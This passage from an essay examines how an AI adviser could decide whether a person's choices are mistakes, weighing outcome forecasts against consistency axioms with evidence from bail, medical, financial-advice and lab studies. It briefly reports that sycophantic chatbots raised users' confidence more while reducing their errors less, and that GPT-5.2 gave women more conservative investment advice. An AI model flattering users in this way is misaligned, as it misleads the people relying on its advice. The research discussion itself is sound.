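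The system also needs a counterfactual, a prediction of what would happen if the person chose differently. If the old employer is about to close, staying leads to a job search rather than another decade at $80,000. Which alternatives to include is a separate decision. It matters because the definition requires only one better option for a flag, so a longer list can add flags but never remove them. The start-up might have a better predicted result than the old job but a worse one than a third employer the user has never heard of.

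The margin allows for forecasting errors and for the trouble of dealing with advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes an adviser for experts that offers advice only when it is likely to be worth the effort of considering it, given the chance that the expert will accept it. If a correction would save someone $300 but they have only a 20% chance of accepting it, it is worth $60 on average. If considering it takes an hour that they value at $80, the adviser should not offer it. In tests that combined real data with simulated experts, the most common kind of adviser, built to be as accurate as possible on its own, sometimes left people worse off than having no adviser.

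This kind of margin determines when to speak, though, and a choice can be a mistake without being worth an interruption. A preference learner that never interrupts still needs a margin, but only to allow for uncertainty in its forecasts.

### The four gambles again

The user chose A over B and D over C. With a margin of zero, three measures give three different verdicts.

| Measure | A compared with B | Verdict on A | D compared with C | Verdict on D |
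|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected money | $3,000 and $3,200 | Mistake | $800 and $750 | No mistake |
| Chance of ending with nothing | 0% and 20% | No mistake | 80% and 75% | Mistake |
| Worst possible result | $3,000 and $0 | No mistake | $0 and $0 | No mistake |

The first two measures disagree about both choices, but each finds exactly one mistake. This is no coincidence. C and D are A and B behind a one-in-four draw, so for any measure that gives each prize a score and averages the scores,

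$$E[M(D)] - E[M(C)] \;=\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,\big(E[M(B)] - E[M(A)]\big)$$

The user chose A and D, so one of the two choices must be wrong on any such measure, unless the options tie. Unlike independence, the outcome benchmark identifies which one is wrong, but only because someone has already picked the measure.

The worst possible result is not an average, so the equation does not apply to it, and the user makes no error by this measure. A designer who thinks people should protect themselves against the worst case would find nothing to correct.

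A system with a fixed margin can treat the same judgement as an error in one question and as acceptable in another, because the gap between A and B is always four times the gap between C and D. Suppose the system uses expected money with a margin of $100, and another user chooses A and C, which is consistent. The system flags A, which costs $200 on average, but accepts C, which costs only $50, even though both choices express the same view about whether $3,000 is better than an 80% chance of $4,000. This is sensible if the margin is used to decide when to interrupt someone, since $50 matters less than $200.

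### Judges and doctors

The method grew out of research on experts who make the same kind of decision thousands of times. Judges in New York City decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases to forecast the risk of releasing each defendant, then compared its forecasts with the judges' decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of predicted risk. If they had ranked defendants as the model did, the extra people would have come from the risky end. In simulations, following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

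Comparisons outside the courtroom have been less one-sided. According to *Man and machine*, people sometimes match the accuracy of algorithms and sometimes fall short. Some of those experiments gave participants immediate feedback on each prediction, which judges don't get, and neater information than judges have.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer applied the approach to emergency doctors' decisions about which patients to test for a heart attack. Their 2022 study found that doctors tested patients whom the model had rated as low-risk, and that these patients rarely benefited. Doctors also left some high-risk patients untested, and many of those patients later had serious heart problems or died. A financial incentive to test too much could explain the overtesting but not the missed tests, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that the doctors were misjudging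 risk.

The measure was comparatively easy to choose here, since few people would dispute that a missed heart attack is bad. The difficulty was finding out what would have happened if the expert had chosen differently.

### Results for the path not taken

When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the expert's decisions determine which results enter the data. More data of the same kind doesn't solve it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that a larger sample leaves the original results missing and adds more people whose results are missing too. A more capable AI system with the same records would still lack those results.

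Kleinberg's group got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. New York assigns cases more or less at random, so a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants. Suppose each sees 100. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss their court date, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 do. The researchers can use the model to pick the 30 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then check whether fewer than 12 of the remaining 60 missed court. These results are on record because the lenient judge released all 90. But the method can't test a proposal to release people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

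The same figures also give a range for how many defendants the strict judge kept from missing court. If the lenient judge had released the last 10 defendants too, none, some or all of them might have missed court, for a total of 18 to 28. The same range applies to the strict judge's defendants because the two groups are similar. Of those the strict judge released, 12 missed court, so between 6 and 16 of the 40 jailed (15% to 40%) would have missed court if released.

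Ignoring the gap can produce forecasts worse than useless. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart disease doesn't show up on an ECG, but doctors may suspect it from symptoms or blood tests.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have this hidden disease. Doctors pick up on other signs and test 45 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 healthy patients. The disease rate is 32% among the 140 tested patients and 0.6% among the untested. In a second group of 1,000 patients, all with worrying ECGs, 200 have the disease, and doctors test 90% of the group regardless of other signs. The rate is therefore 20% among both the tested and the untested. A model that learns only from tested patients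 would predict a higher risk for patients with normal ECGs than for those with worrying ones, although the opposite is true among the untested patients it is supposed to help.

Schubert and colleagues found this sort of reversal in real data. They trained three models on patients who had undergone an invasive heart test, to predict which of them would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. They scored the models by how often they ranked a patient who had the bad result above one who did not, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 74% to 77% among tested patients but only 38% to 48% among untested patients, for whom the researchers had to use serious heart problems within 30 days in place of the missing diagnosis. Models trained on types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG still scored 68% to 71% on the untested group, while one trained on unstable angina, which can occur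 with a normal ECG, scored 31%.

A designer who checked these models only on tested patients would have thought them good enough to correct doctors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer make a stronger case against the doctors because they followed what happened to untested patients.

After a cardiac arrest, doctors' treatment decisions can make it impossible to know whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients whose outcome is certain from those whose outcome is not, and uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to the rest. The model's predictions can then be compared with those estimates. But for the patients with uncertain outcomes, a flag on a doctor's decision would mean only that the decision conflicts with other doctors' opinions.

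### What the expert saw

An expert who departs from a forecast may also have information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example. A formula predicts that a man will probably go to the movies, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg.

Meehl nevertheless concluded that formulas usually predict better than clinicians. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) argues that the rules of the comparison guarantee this result. If predictions can use only recorded data and are judged by their average accuracy, the best prediction for each person depends only on how often the event happened among people with the same data. A formula can calculate that rate, and a clinician can at best match the formula. Exceptions like the broken leg are too rare to affect average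 accuracy much. But the forecast for the man with the broken leg is wrong, and a system that relied on it would wrongly flag an error.

Evidence from bail decisions suggests that experts often lack useful private knowledge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm, so a rule of always siding with it would have been wrong for those judges.

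These results don't carry over easily to people who ask a chatbot about their own lives. A judge sees a defendant briefly, but someone thinking about leaving a job knows their own savings, health and relationship with their boss, and may not have told the chatbot about any of them.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers what researchers can conclude when the judge sees more than the record contains. In general, the data only narrow the answer to a range. To get a single figure, the paper has to assume that the judge has no useful private knowledge, meaning that among defendants with the same record, the judge's choice of whom to release is unrelated to how they would behave.

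Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, found a way to identify some mistakes without that assumption. He calls a judge's decisions mistaken only if no combination of goals and private information could justify them, given accurate beliefs about risk. With no further restrictions, the test can never find a mistake. A judge who seems too harsh on young defendants, for example, might care about age for its own sake, or might have learned something in the courtroom. To detect mistakes, the researcher has to name some characteristics that affect the judge's estimate of risk but not the judge's goals, such as a record of missed court dates, and has to set limits on the missing results, like the 15% to 40% calculated above.

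Suppose the strict judge in that example also released a group of defendants with worse records, of whom 45% missed court. The judge was then releasing people with a 45% risk while jailing people whose risk was at most 40%. Private information can't explain this. If a judge releases everyone below some level of risk and jails everyone above it, the people released will be less risky on average than the people jailed, however the judge assesses risk. The only other explanation is that the judge's goals differ between the two groups, which the first condition rules out.

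By this test, at least 20% of New York City judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes. They reacted too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. Rambachan simulated handing decisions to an algorithm and measured the result by a weighted average of missed court dates and people jailed. Replacing these judges only where they made mistakes did at least as well as leaving all decisions to them, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse, depending on the weights. Good evidence of some errors therefore doesn't show that a system would do better everywhere.

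AI advisers and preference learners will rarely have evidence this good. Nobody assigns workers to start-ups at random, and most people decide whether to join one only a few times. The system has to base its forecast on people who resemble the user in the available data, and those who left their jobs may have had reasons that are missing from it.

### Financial advice over a simulated lifetime

When results are missing, researchers can simulate them. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated the results of following a chatbot's advice. They recruited a representative sample of about 1,000 US adults. Each participant wrote three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend in the coming year, and one asking how to invest their savings.

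The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no wealth, retire at 65 and can live to 89. For each year of a simulated life, the program picks a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures with the simulated person's own. It sends the prompt to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and a smaller model converts the reply into dollar amounts. For one 22-year-old earning $29,480, the advice came to spending $22,847 and saving $6,633, mostly in a broad stock fund. The program then draws that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns.

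People who followed the advice had over $1 million at retirement. More than 99% of them owned stocks at some point, whereas a third of the survey respondents owned none. Nearly all had sizeable savings by age 30, while more than 20% of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000. Choukhmane and colleagues conclude that the advice would bring most people closer to life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread spending over a lifetime. They caution that this assumes people would follow the advice.

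A choice can be closer to the theory without making the person better off. The benchmark is a model in which an imaginary person chooses how much to spend, save and invest to maximize expected utility over a lifetime. That person obeys independence and the other axioms by construction, so this version of the outcome benchmark has the coherence benchmark built into it. Some of its results also follow from the model's assumptions. The researchers set the returns on individual stocks and cryptocurrency so that neither could improve the balance of risk and return, so the ideal investor never holds either. The ideal investor also holds more stocks when young than GPT-5.2 recommended. That difference would shrink if the model assumed that pay tends to fall when stock prices do and that owning stocks has some fixed cost.

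The comparison with current behavior also falls short of the formal definition. It compares the present finances of real respondents with those of simulated people who have followed the advice since age 22. To show that a respondent is making a mistake, the researchers would need to forecast that person's future both with and without the advice.

They also looked for the preferences that would make GPT-5.2's advice optimal. The implied attitude to risk was within the usual range, but the discount factor, which measures patience, was 1.044, meaning that utility a year from now counts for 4.4% more than the same utility today. Economists normally assume that it counts for less. Wanting to leave money to heirs could explain such heavy saving, but almost nobody had mentioned that in their prompts. The researchers suggest that the advice may reflect a form of paternalism, or help people who would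 otherwise save too little. The advice is means paternalism for a user who wants to save more and keeps failing, and ends paternalism for one who is content to spend more now.

Other weaknesses don't depend on how patient the user is. About 30% of the recommended savings rates were multiples of 10%. After a job loss that halved income, the simulated people cut their spending by about half, despite having emergency savings. A more detailed prompt, with full information about the person's finances and the economy, reduced that drop and lowered the discount factor to 0.99, so some of the adviser's errors came from information missing from people's prompts. The detailed prompt did not make GPT-5.2 rebalance investments after the market moved.

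The advice also differed by gender. Using only women's prompts led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than using only men's, because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks. When the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that hadn't mentioned gender, the label alone accounted for about a third of the gap in recommended stocks. Women got worse advice as measured by wealth, but if the measure also includes risk, the answer depends on how much risk these women wanted to take, which the label doesn't show. Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether the model was making a reasonable inference or repeating a stereotype.

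### Advice in thirty tasks

A study that observes real decisions made after real advice doesn't have to assume that people follow the advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each of them 10 tasks from a set of 30. In each task, participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. They then either made their final choice immediately or first discussed it with a chatbot for up to four minutes. Some chatbots had instructions to be more sycophantic than usual.

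Seven of the tasks, such as working out a tax bill, were objective, meaning they had a correct answer. In another, participants decided how good an offer should be before they stopped searching for a better one. The correct answer was the threshold with the highest expected profit, so a good decision still counted as correct after an unlucky draw. In a third, they revised a probability after seeing new evidence, and the correct answer came from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so consistently. The outcome and coherence benchmarks agree on this task because the experimenters had supplied all the probabilities.

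Participants' errors on the objective tasks were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than without it. If errors on the tax bill had a standard deviation of $1,000, that would be an improvement of $120. This is a modest gain from a conversation of about three minutes, and the chatbot achieved it despite being sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning.

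In the subjective tasks, the best choice depended on what the participant wanted. In one, participants decided how much money to send to a stranger. In another, they stated what guaranteed payment would be worth as much to them as a 50% chance of $3. The four gambles would belong in this group. Conlon and Schwardmann could not directly measure the quality of these decisions because they had no standard other than the participant's own.

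They did find that the chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Across all tasks, the gap between those who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had expected it to grow. But a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. If someone meant to give a stranger $2 but gives $1 after a chat, we can't tell from the data which amount was the mistake.

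Conlon and Schwardmann measured decision quality indirectly, by asking participants how certain they were that they had made the best decision for themselves. Certainty rose by 0.12 standard deviations in the subjective tasks and 0.14 in the objective ones. They take this as a sign that the advice was informative, but their results in the objective tasks, where they could check for errors, give a reason to doubt it. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

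## Do inconsistent people do worse?

If people who break axioms reliably ended up poorer or less well informed, the choice between the two benchmarks would matter much less. A system could then treat contradictions, which it can find without forecasting, as warnings of bad results. Researchers have looked for such a link in laboratory trading, beliefs about medicine and household wealth, and their findings conflict.

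### Looking for people who lost money

The most direct evidence would be a case of someone losing money because their preferences were inconsistent. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the literature for such cases in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*. They found 107 articles on money pumps, but none showed a trader repeatedly exploiting a real person's cyclic preferences.

They also searched for the costs of preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. In a well-known pair, the first gamble offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The second offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the first but ask a higher price for the second. Suppose someone prices the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader could sell this person the second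 gamble for $5, swap it for the first, which the person prefers, and then buy the first back for $3. The person would be $2 poorer and hold neither gamble.

Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether people lost money because of them. In these experiments, the researchers made trades that exploited participants' reversals, a practice called arbitrage. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after the ninth. Chu and Chu (1990) counted 55 reversals in one group before the trades and one after three trades. In Cherry and Shogren (2007), three rounds ended the reversals for all but 2 of 54 participants. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found no drop in the number of reversals, which was low to begin with, but the average cost of each fell by 39%.

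So reversals can cost money, and most people stop making them once they lose some. But the experimenters exploited each reversal promptly, and participants could see the loss. Someone whose reversals are never exploited loses nothing and has no reason to learn. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) ran six rounds with real money but no arbitrage, and reversals did not become less common. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more frequent.

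Arkes and colleagues found even less evidence that other kinds of inconsistency do harm. Hundreds of studies show that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The only signs of harm came from some negotiation exercises in which the number of deals students reached could affect their grades. In those exercises, describing the stakes as losses led to fewer deals but sometimes to higher combined profits.

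They then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of contradictions that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought one deserved a closer look. In that study, people bet hypothetical money as if two events together were more likely than one of them alone. An older experiment had found something similar with real payoffs. For the same prize, a bet on both events is worse than a bet on one because it can't pay more often.

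Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none. More than 99% of the articles on reversals never tested for harm, so the absence of reported losses mostly reflects what researchers chose to study. Some may have thought the harm too obvious to test, while others may have looked, found none and failed to get the result published. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gigerenzer concedes this too, but uses the missing evidence to argue against governments that steer people away from their supposed biases. This is a fair objection to anyone, including the designer of an AI adviser, who justifies corrections by the money they save.

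### Inconsistent people with higher payoffs

In one experiment, inconsistent people did better. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, gave 881 people in Canada 72 choices. In 40 of them, participants chose between $65 and a larger sum later, such as $65 today or $78 in a year. The researchers then delayed both dates by a day, a month or a year. They called people time-inconsistent if the return they required for the same wait depended on when the wait began, and 758 of the 881 did this at least once. The other 32 choices involved gambles, and the researchers counted 553 people who violated expected utility theory.

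Berg and colleagues added up the expected value of each person's choices, discounting later payments by 5% a year. Time-inconsistent people averaged $213 more than consistent ones, and people who violated expected utility theory averaged $112 more than those who didn't. The highest total was $1,159 more than the lowest. Part of the $112 advantage came from taking more risk, and adjusting for this cut it to $56. The $213 advantage hardly changed, even after further adjustments for age, income, debt and success at school.

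Much of the advantage comes from who the consistent people were. Someone who always takes the earlier $65, even over $195 a year later, whatever the starting date, is perfectly consistent but gets the lowest possible total on these questions. Someone who always waits is just as consistent and does very well. The comparison therefore depends on how many people are at each extreme. When the researchers compared one-month waits starting today with one-month waits starting in a year, 36% of the consistent people refused every offer to wait and 23% accepted every one. Among people whose answers changed, 42.5% accepted every offer at the later date.

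Patient choices therefore earned more money in this experiment, and many impatient people were consistent. If a system made people more consistent by changing their patient choices to match their impatient ones, they would earn less. These results don't show that a patient person would gain by becoming inconsistent. Patience also doesn't explain as easily why time-inconsistent people did about $14 better on the gambles, which involved no waiting.

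Berg and colleagues' count of people who broke expected utility theory is too high, or at least not justified by the main test. In that test, people chose between a sure $60 and an even chance of $120 or nothing, then between a sure $60 and an even chance of $80 or $40. Berg and colleagues counted 422 people as violators because they took the safe option in one question and the risky option in the other. But if $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 have utilities of 0, 50, 60, 75 and 80 for someone, the first gamble has an expected utility of 40 and the second 62.5, compared with 60 for the sure $60. That person would take the sure money first and the gamble second, and would obey every axiom, because the theory allows people to be cautious at some amounts and bold at others.

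Expected money is also a poor measure of how well people did. A participant with rent due on Friday might sensibly take $65 today over $78 in a year, and one paying 30% interest on a credit card would gain more by taking the $65 and paying down the card. Both would score lower for these choices on a measure that discounts by 5%. The stakes were also small, and how someone handles $65 in a laboratory may reveal little about how they handle a mortgage.

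### Consistent beliefs about a cancer test

Beliefs allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can check them against facts without deciding what people ought to want. For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) interviewed 133 men, nearly all economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. They asked about the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer.

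The interviewer explained that among men in their fifties without symptoms, about 5% test positive and 2.5% have the cancer. Each participant then estimated the chance that a man with a positive test has cancer, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. Both answers involve the same group, men who have cancer and also test positive, so

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive}) \times 5\% \;=\; P(\text{positive} \mid \text{cancer}) \times 2.5\%$$

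The first answer must therefore be half the second. Answers of 35% and 70% pass this test and are close to the published figures of 34% and 68%. Answers of 5% and 10% also pass, though both are far too low.

The researchers measured accuracy with two separate questions, about an American man's lifetime chance of being diagnosed with prostate cancer (17.7% according to published estimates) and of dying from it (2.8%). Among the 125 men with both scores, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, or practically zero. The 24 perfectly consistent men, who included the two least accurate in the sample, were somewhat less accurate on average than the rest, though this difference could be chance.

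With 125 people, a result of −0.042 is compatible with a true correlation of anything from about −0.22 to 0.13. A strong link between inconsistency and inaccuracy is therefore unlikely in this group, and this is better evidence than a literature search that found few relevant studies. But the comparison is narrow. The researchers used separate questions so that one score would not mathematically determine the other. As a result, they compared arithmetic about a test with knowledge of how common a disease is, and skill at the arithmetic doesn't give people that knowledge. The result still suggests that an AI adviser should check whether a user's medical beliefs are true, not only whether they fit together.

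Inconsistency didn't predict which men had taken the test, either. Their decisions depended more on advice from doctors and relatives than on their beliefs about the risks.

### When better methods produce more contradictions

Consistency does help accuracy in one respect. The doctor from earlier put a patient's chance of recovery at 70% and the chance of no recovery at 35%. Lowering both by 2.5 points makes them add up to 100%. If we measure error by adding the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, it falls from 0.2125 to 0.21125 if the patient recovers, and from 0.9125 to 0.91125 if not. The doctor's figures become more accurate either way, although the improvement is tiny.

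This is an example of a general result about probabilities. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* explains that moving an inconsistent set of probabilities to the nearest consistent set makes it more accurate in every possible case, under a range of error measures. David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote the article, argues that accuracy and coherence can still conflict, because people have to choose methods for reaching judgments and the more accurate method may produce more contradictions. He makes the same argument about the quality of decisions.

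Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, illustrates this with three cars, all with the automatic transmission that the buyer wants.

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheaper car is consistent, but ends up with the one-star car whenever it is available. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and chooses the safer car instead. This buyer prefers A to B and B to C, because the prices are close and the first car in each pair is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer prefers C to A, and the preferences form a cycle. If an extra 1.5 stars are worth $900 to the buyer, this inconsistent method gives a better result than always choosing the cheaper car in two of the three comparisons, and the same result in the third.

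The buyer would do better still to trade price against safety at the same rate every time, $600 a star. They would then prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, with no cycle. But they would have to put a price on safety and weigh it in every comparison, and real cars differ in many more ways than two. Thorstad's argument is about people who can't spare the time and attention to do this for everything they buy. An AI adviser could make consistency easier by doing much of the weighing, though it would still need to find out what a star is worth to the buyer.

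People also contradict themselves because they use different methods at different times. In another of Thorstad's examples, a shopper compares two cereals carefully, picks the muesli and then keeps buying it out of habit. Over the months the boxes shrink and the price rises. One week the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to granola. Neither cereal has changed since the week before, so the last two purchases conflict. The shopper could have stayed consistent by never comparing again, but would then have kept buying the worse cereal.

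A preference learner trained on this shopper's history would have data on months of muesli purchases and one box of granola. If it treated the granola as noise, it would discard the choice the shopper had thought about most recently and reorder the muesli.

Thorstad's examples show that a sensible way of deciding can lead to contradictions, so a system needs more than a contradiction to conclude that someone has reasoned badly. He doesn't claim that accuracy and coherence always conflict, and his examples don't measure how often they do.

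### Consistency and household wealth

The main evidence on the other side comes from the Dutch panel in which Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 adults the two-account task. They compared CCEI scores with household wealth, which they measured as savings, investments, property and business assets minus debts, excluding pensions. They used the score of the person most involved in each household's finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth. The figure ranged from 15% to 19% across the analyses.

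The analysis adjusts for current income, education, occupation, age and household structure. The researchers also tried controlling for income from two earlier years, willingness to take risks, conscientiousness (a personality trait that includes being careful and organized) and how likely people thought they were to reach 80. None of these additions changed the link between consistency and wealth much. This makes it less likely that consistent people were richer simply because they had earned more, were more cautious or expected to live longer.

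The estimate is still imprecise. If consistency and wealth were unrelated, a result at least as strong as the main one would occur about 2% of the time. The main analysis left out 74 households with negative wealth, some of which may have made especially costly decisions. When the researchers measured wealth in euros instead of proportionally, which allows for negative values, the probability of such a chance result was about 5%.

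Choi and colleagues interpret the link between consistency and wealth as a sign of general decision-making skill, which could produce both. Some of their participants had also taken a three-question test in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the participant has to work out the price of the ball (5 cents). Each additional correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and the link between consistency and wealth was somewhat weaker when the analysis included this test. Wealth might also improve consistency, since people with more money to manage get more practice. In either case, an adviser that removed the contradictions from someone's choices would not necessarily make them richer.

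Home ownership accounts for some of the pattern. People with scores one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own their home, and Dutch tax law strongly favored owners with mortgages. Buying a home was therefore often a good financial decision, but someone who rents all their life because they like to move can still satisfy every consistency axiom.

After controlling for the ordinary score, the researchers found no separate link between the mirror score and wealth. A link would be expected if consistency predicts wealth because it detects costly errors, since the mirror images also expose people who consistently choose the worse gamble. The researchers suggest that the mirror score may be a noisier measure of the same ability, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

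Wealth is also an imperfect measure of good decisions, because some people save little by choice. A couple who spent their savings on a year abroad have less wealth, but they may be glad they went.

On average, people with low incomes lost 3.3 percentage points more of their budgets to inconsistency than people with high incomes. Less educated people lost 2.6 points more than more educated people, women 2.4 points more than men, and older people 5.1 points more than younger people. These differences are small compared with the variation within each group (one standard deviation in the wealth analysis was roughly 12 or 13 points), so a user's age or sex is a poor guide to their consistency.

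### How much a score reveals about a person

A link across hundreds of households can be real even if the score is a poor guide to any one person. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, using eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. By the standard they used, reliability below 0.5 is poor, and 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate.

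In the Dutch data, comparing scores from two halves of each person's choices gave a reliability of 0.503. A score from all 25 choices should be somewhat more reliable. Across the other data, the reliability of the CCEI ranged from 0.18 to 0.63. It was lower still when the same people did the same task with a different screen layout. Participants shared money with a friend by clicking on a graph, moving a slider or picking from a list, and agreement between the three versions ranged from 0.07 to 0.41.

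The more likely explanation is that most people are fairly consistent, so there isn't much lasting difference between them for the score to detect. Careless mistakes don't seem to be the main reason, because neither consistency nor reliability improved when the researchers let some participants revise a random selection of their choices.

Low reliability doesn't undermine the Dutch wealth result, because random error in a score usually makes its link with other things look weaker than it is. But it makes judgments about individuals much less certain. Suppose a user scores 0.70 in a group that averages 0.88, and the reliability is 0.5. The best forecast of their next score is 0.79, halfway between their score and the average. Nitsch and colleagues found that a person's own score predicted their next one about half as well as assuming the group average. A system that labeled this user inconsistent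 and took the 0.70 at face value would forecast too low a score.

### What one contradiction reveals

An AI system usually has less evidence than a score from 25 choices. It may have only two conflicting purchases, or two conflicting answers in a chat. From these it can conclude that no single, fixed ranking of the options, as it has described them, explains both choices. It can't tell which choice to change, or whether either was a mistake.

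Choi and colleagues write that people can contradict themselves because they slip when entering a choice, miscalculate, use a shortcut, or because something that matters to them changes between choices. Choices that follow a consistent rule can also look contradictory. Arkes and colleagues retell an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest won't take the last apple from a fruit basket but takes one if there are two. To a system that recorded only what the guest took, adding the second apple would appear to reverse the guest's preference between an apple and nothing.

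A single contradiction is also weak evidence about someone's ability, because most people produce at least one, as 77% of participants did in the Dutch experiment. Suppose that half of the participants were bad decision-makers, and that 90% of them contradicted themselves at least once, compared with 64% of the others. Finding a contradiction would then raise the chance that someone was a bad decision-maker only from 50% to 58%. It should change the chance that they will end up poorer even less, because wealth also depends on many other things.

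A system can do better by checking for losses directly. If a user is about to pay $5 for one gamble, swap it for another and sell that for $3, the system can warn that these trades will lose $2. It can calculate this from the prices alone, and would have the same reason to warn a user whose preferences were perfectly consistent. The user who chose A and D in the four gambles faces no such loss.

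## What choosers themselves count as mistakes

An AI adviser could settle whether this user made a mistake by showing them that A and D conflict and asking which choice, if either, was wrong. The user's answer could fill a gap in both benchmarks because no one else would have to pick a measure.

Savage applied this test to himself. After making choices that broke one of his own axioms, he reversed a preference and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Later researchers have tried the test on other people, with conflicting results.

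### Choosing rules, then breaking them

Most of the recent work on this question builds on an experiment in Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person would not stand by the violation after understanding what the axiom and their own choices imply. Their main sample was 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

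Participants first looked at rules drawn with colored circles, which stood for gambles with prizes between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Someone who selected transitivity and preferred the red gamble to the blue and the blue to the green would automatically get red over green. Their decisions could determine their pay, so they had a reason to select only rules they wanted to follow in every case. Of the 18 rules, six were axioms, six were the axioms' opposites, and six were meaningless fillers. The opposite of transitivity, for example, would give the same person green over red. The opposites measured how readily people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%.

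Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had taken from studies where people often broke the axioms. Selecting an axiom did not help people obey it. People who had selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

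The experiment covered four axioms besides transitivity and independence. Dominance requires people to choose one gamble over another if it is at least as likely to reach every prize level and more likely to reach some. Irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks an option from three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. Consistency requires people to choose the same way when the same pair comes up again. Branch independence requires that if two gambles share a possible result with the same probability, replacing that result with another in both gambles leaves the preference between them unchanged.

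| Axiom | Selected the rule | Broke it at least once, among those who selected it | Conflicts: changed gambles to fit | Conflicts: dropped the rule | Conflicts: left as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
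| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Across all six axioms, when participants' gambles conflicted with a rule they wanted to follow, they changed the gambles to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations by people who wanted to follow an axiom were mistaken choices of gambles. When the rule was the opposite of an axiom, participants dropped the rule in 35% of conflicts and changed their gambles in 20%.

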